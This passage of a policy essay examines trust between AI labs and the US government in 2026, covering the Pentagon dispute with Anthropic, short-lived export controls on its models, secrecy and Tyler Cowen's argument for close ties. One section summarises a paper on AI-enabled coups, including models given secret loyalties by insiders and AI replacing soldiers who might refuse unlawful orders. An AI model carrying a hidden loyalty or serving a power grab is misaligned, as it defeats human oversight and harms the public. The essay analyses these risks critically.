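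Mythos shows that disclosure can continue after trust breaks down, but the case may not be typical. On 26 March, Lin had temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's government-wide ban. Anthropic also had a model that officials badly wanted, and looking useful helped it in its lawsuit. A lab with an ordinary product and no injunction might have had less reason to contact officials and been less likely to get a response.

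The larger worry is about other labs. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials warned that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Employees of several AI companies told Lin's court that the measures could discourage experts from openly discussing AI's dangers.

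So far this is a prediction. Anthropic did not go quiet, since Amodei published both of his essays on slowing AI development after the designation. Silence at other labs would be hard to detect, because outsiders don't see the concerns a lab keeps to itself.

The private negotiations had stayed polite for months, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. If Lin is right that the refusal led to the punishment, other labs have reason to disagree with officials only in private. That might keep relations warm, but legislators and voters would then learn less about what the government wants from AI companies. The appeals court rejected that link, so it remains in dispute.

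### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026), including American customers, whom the letter did not forbid to use them.

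Little is public about what officials knew or who told them. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so outsiders depended on Anthropic's description of it. A senior official gave the government's side anonymously in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Fable 5 had vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had responded recklessly and been unwilling to address the government's concerns, and that its conduct had created a lack of trust. These accounts don't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, or whether officials learned of them from Anthropic, government testers or someone else.

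Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* confirms. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means that an export reaches someone who should not have it. The unnamed official had instead complained of flaws and bad behaviour. The two explanations may be compatible, since a flaw in a model's safeguards could give a hostile user abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold.

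Without the technical findings, outsiders can't tell whether more trust between Anthropic and the government would have led to a better outcome in this episode. Supporters of high-trust relationships could argue that officials who trusted Anthropic might have settled the matter with a few calls, and customers would have kept their access. But too much trust might also have led officials to accept Anthropic's assurances about a dangerous model.

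The episode also fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that cooperation works best when backed by penalties. The company and the officials reached an outcome both could accept within 18 days, while the company was losing business. But it is a poor example of their pyramid of escalating penalties, because the first known penalty took a product off the market. The official says Anthropic had already ignored milder requests, but that is one side's account of a dispute.

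### Rules for one company at a time

Trump's June executive order ruled out using its testing process to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, Lutnick used a different power to impose a licence requirement on one company. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented and says such company-specific actions create uncertainty for the whole industry.

Another lab about to release a model as capable as Fable 5 can't tell from an unpublished letter to a competitor which abilities would require a licence, which safeguards would be enough or how long a review would take. Lutnick's withdrawal only removed the licence requirement for exporters of the Mythos and Fable models, and set no standard for the next model from Anthropic or anyone else.

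Affected companies, their critics and other agencies usually get a chance to find mistakes in a general rule before it takes effect. They had little chance to do so with Lutnick's letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review would presumably have included the security agencies that Trump's order had just put in charge of testing models for cyber capabilities.

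The great advantage of letters is speed. If a lab releases a model with a dangerous flaw, officials can't wait a year for a formal rule, and a rule written in advance may miss the flaw. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its response to the letter, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still allow emergency orders if it required officials to publish their reasons afterwards and let a court review them.

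When officials make policy by letter rather than by general rule, a lab's relationship with them matters more, because the lab has to stay in favour as well as comply. If two labs release models with the same flaw, the one whose chief executive is on good terms with the secretary may get a phone call, while the other may get a letter. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, and showing it would take evidence that another lab's model had a similar flaw. But the possibility gives every lab a reason to seek friends in government for protection, whatever information it has to offer.

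### Trust that serves another end

The relationship visibly failed in both disputes. Misdirected trust, where the two sides work well together towards the wrong end, is harder to notice because neither complains.

A government can use these relationships to favour loyal firms. Trump called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company" when he banned its products, and Amodei's leaked memo claimed that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Trump's insult is good evidence that he was hostile to Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI won its contract through loyalty, because any buyer would prefer a supplier that sets fewer conditions. The former officials quoted by MeriTalk fear that the appeals court's ruling lets future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor". Their claim is about what the law now permits, so even people who dislike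 Anthropic would have reason to worry under a different president.

Officials may also want a national company to succeed. This motive was behind France's support for Mistral and the Japanese economy ministry's promotion of nuclear power, and perhaps behind the White House's request to review American models before British testers saw them. A minister with this aim can have an excellent relationship with a lab, because both want the lab to grow and each can rely on the other to play down bad news. The Fukushima inquiry documented the harm this did in nuclear power. In AI, officials have openly favoured domestic companies, but no investigation has yet traced a harmful decision to that favouritism.

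Of the ways these relationships go wrong, secrecy has the most evidence. Lutnick's letter, the White House testing framework and CAISI's recent assessments all stayed out of public view for weeks or months. Congress often knew little more than the public. When Hegseth wrote to congressional committees in March about the Anthropic designation, he did not say what milder measures he had considered. A House committee questioned Kessler only after the controls had ended.

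National security is a serious reason for some of this secrecy. A published account of Fable 5's vulnerabilities might have taught people how to exploit them. Anthropic's early briefings on Mythos gave officials time to prepare before attackers had anything similar, and a lab would be foolish to share such findings with a government that leaked. Classified tests let experts use real military or intelligence data. These are good reasons to hide the details of a flaw, at least until someone has fixed it, but much weaker reasons to hide the standard a model must meet, who approved a decision or which companies got early access. Legislators can still hear classified evidence in closed session.

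At worst, misdirected trust could help a small group take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people who seize or abuse power have always needed many helpers. Those helpers, such as soldiers and officials, can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that later versions inherit. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A close and confidential relationship between a lab and a head of government could make the first and third easier, because fewer outsiders would know what the lab was supplying.

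The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop concern weapons that need fewer human decisions and surveillance that needs fewer human watchers. Both jobs now depend on people who might refuse an unlawful order, so automating them could remove a check on a coup, though nothing in the 2026 cases shows an attempt at one. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. That is reasonable where courts and legislators can enforce the law, but dangerous where they can't find out what the military is doing.

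Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's second route also gives the Pentagon's suspicions more weight than Lin's ruling might suggest. Michael's memo warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude. He had no evidence of any, and Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered. But a lab's leaders could in principle plant a secret loyalty in a new model, and a government that simply trusted them might not discover it. This danger comes from labs as much as from governments. A better relationship between the two would not remove it, but independent examination of models before governments use them might.

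### The case for keeping governments close

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks distance between AI labs and government would be more dangerous than closeness. In *A simple model of AI governance*, a very short March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he writes that he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration. But he expects a federal government that feels it has no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting forms of government interference that improve safety somewhat and give officials both some control and a feeling of control, but not too much.

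Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials will at least consider taking what a lab refuses to give. Lutnick's letter fits the argument even better. No statute let the government block a dangerous release, so alarmed officials used a trade power written for other purposes, with worldwide effects. Neither was a takeover, as the Pentagon did not carry out its threat and Commerce withdrew its letter within three weeks.

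The Pentagon case also counts against Cowen's model. The government had vetted Anthropic, tested each model before using it and run Claude on classified systems. It had a great deal of control and still threatened the company over the small part it lacked. Close contact may even have made the quarrel worse, since the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

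Cowen's argument supports giving governments defined powers more than it supports trusting relationships. Officials with a clear legal power to stop a release would need to improvise less, whether or not they liked the lab's chief executive. But his remark about the feeling of control favors relationships, because if officials only need to feel in control, a lab could satisfy them with briefings, early access and a committee seat while keeping every real decision for itself. That would keep the government calm until officials learned from the first serious accident how little they controlled. They would then have a stronger reason to take over.
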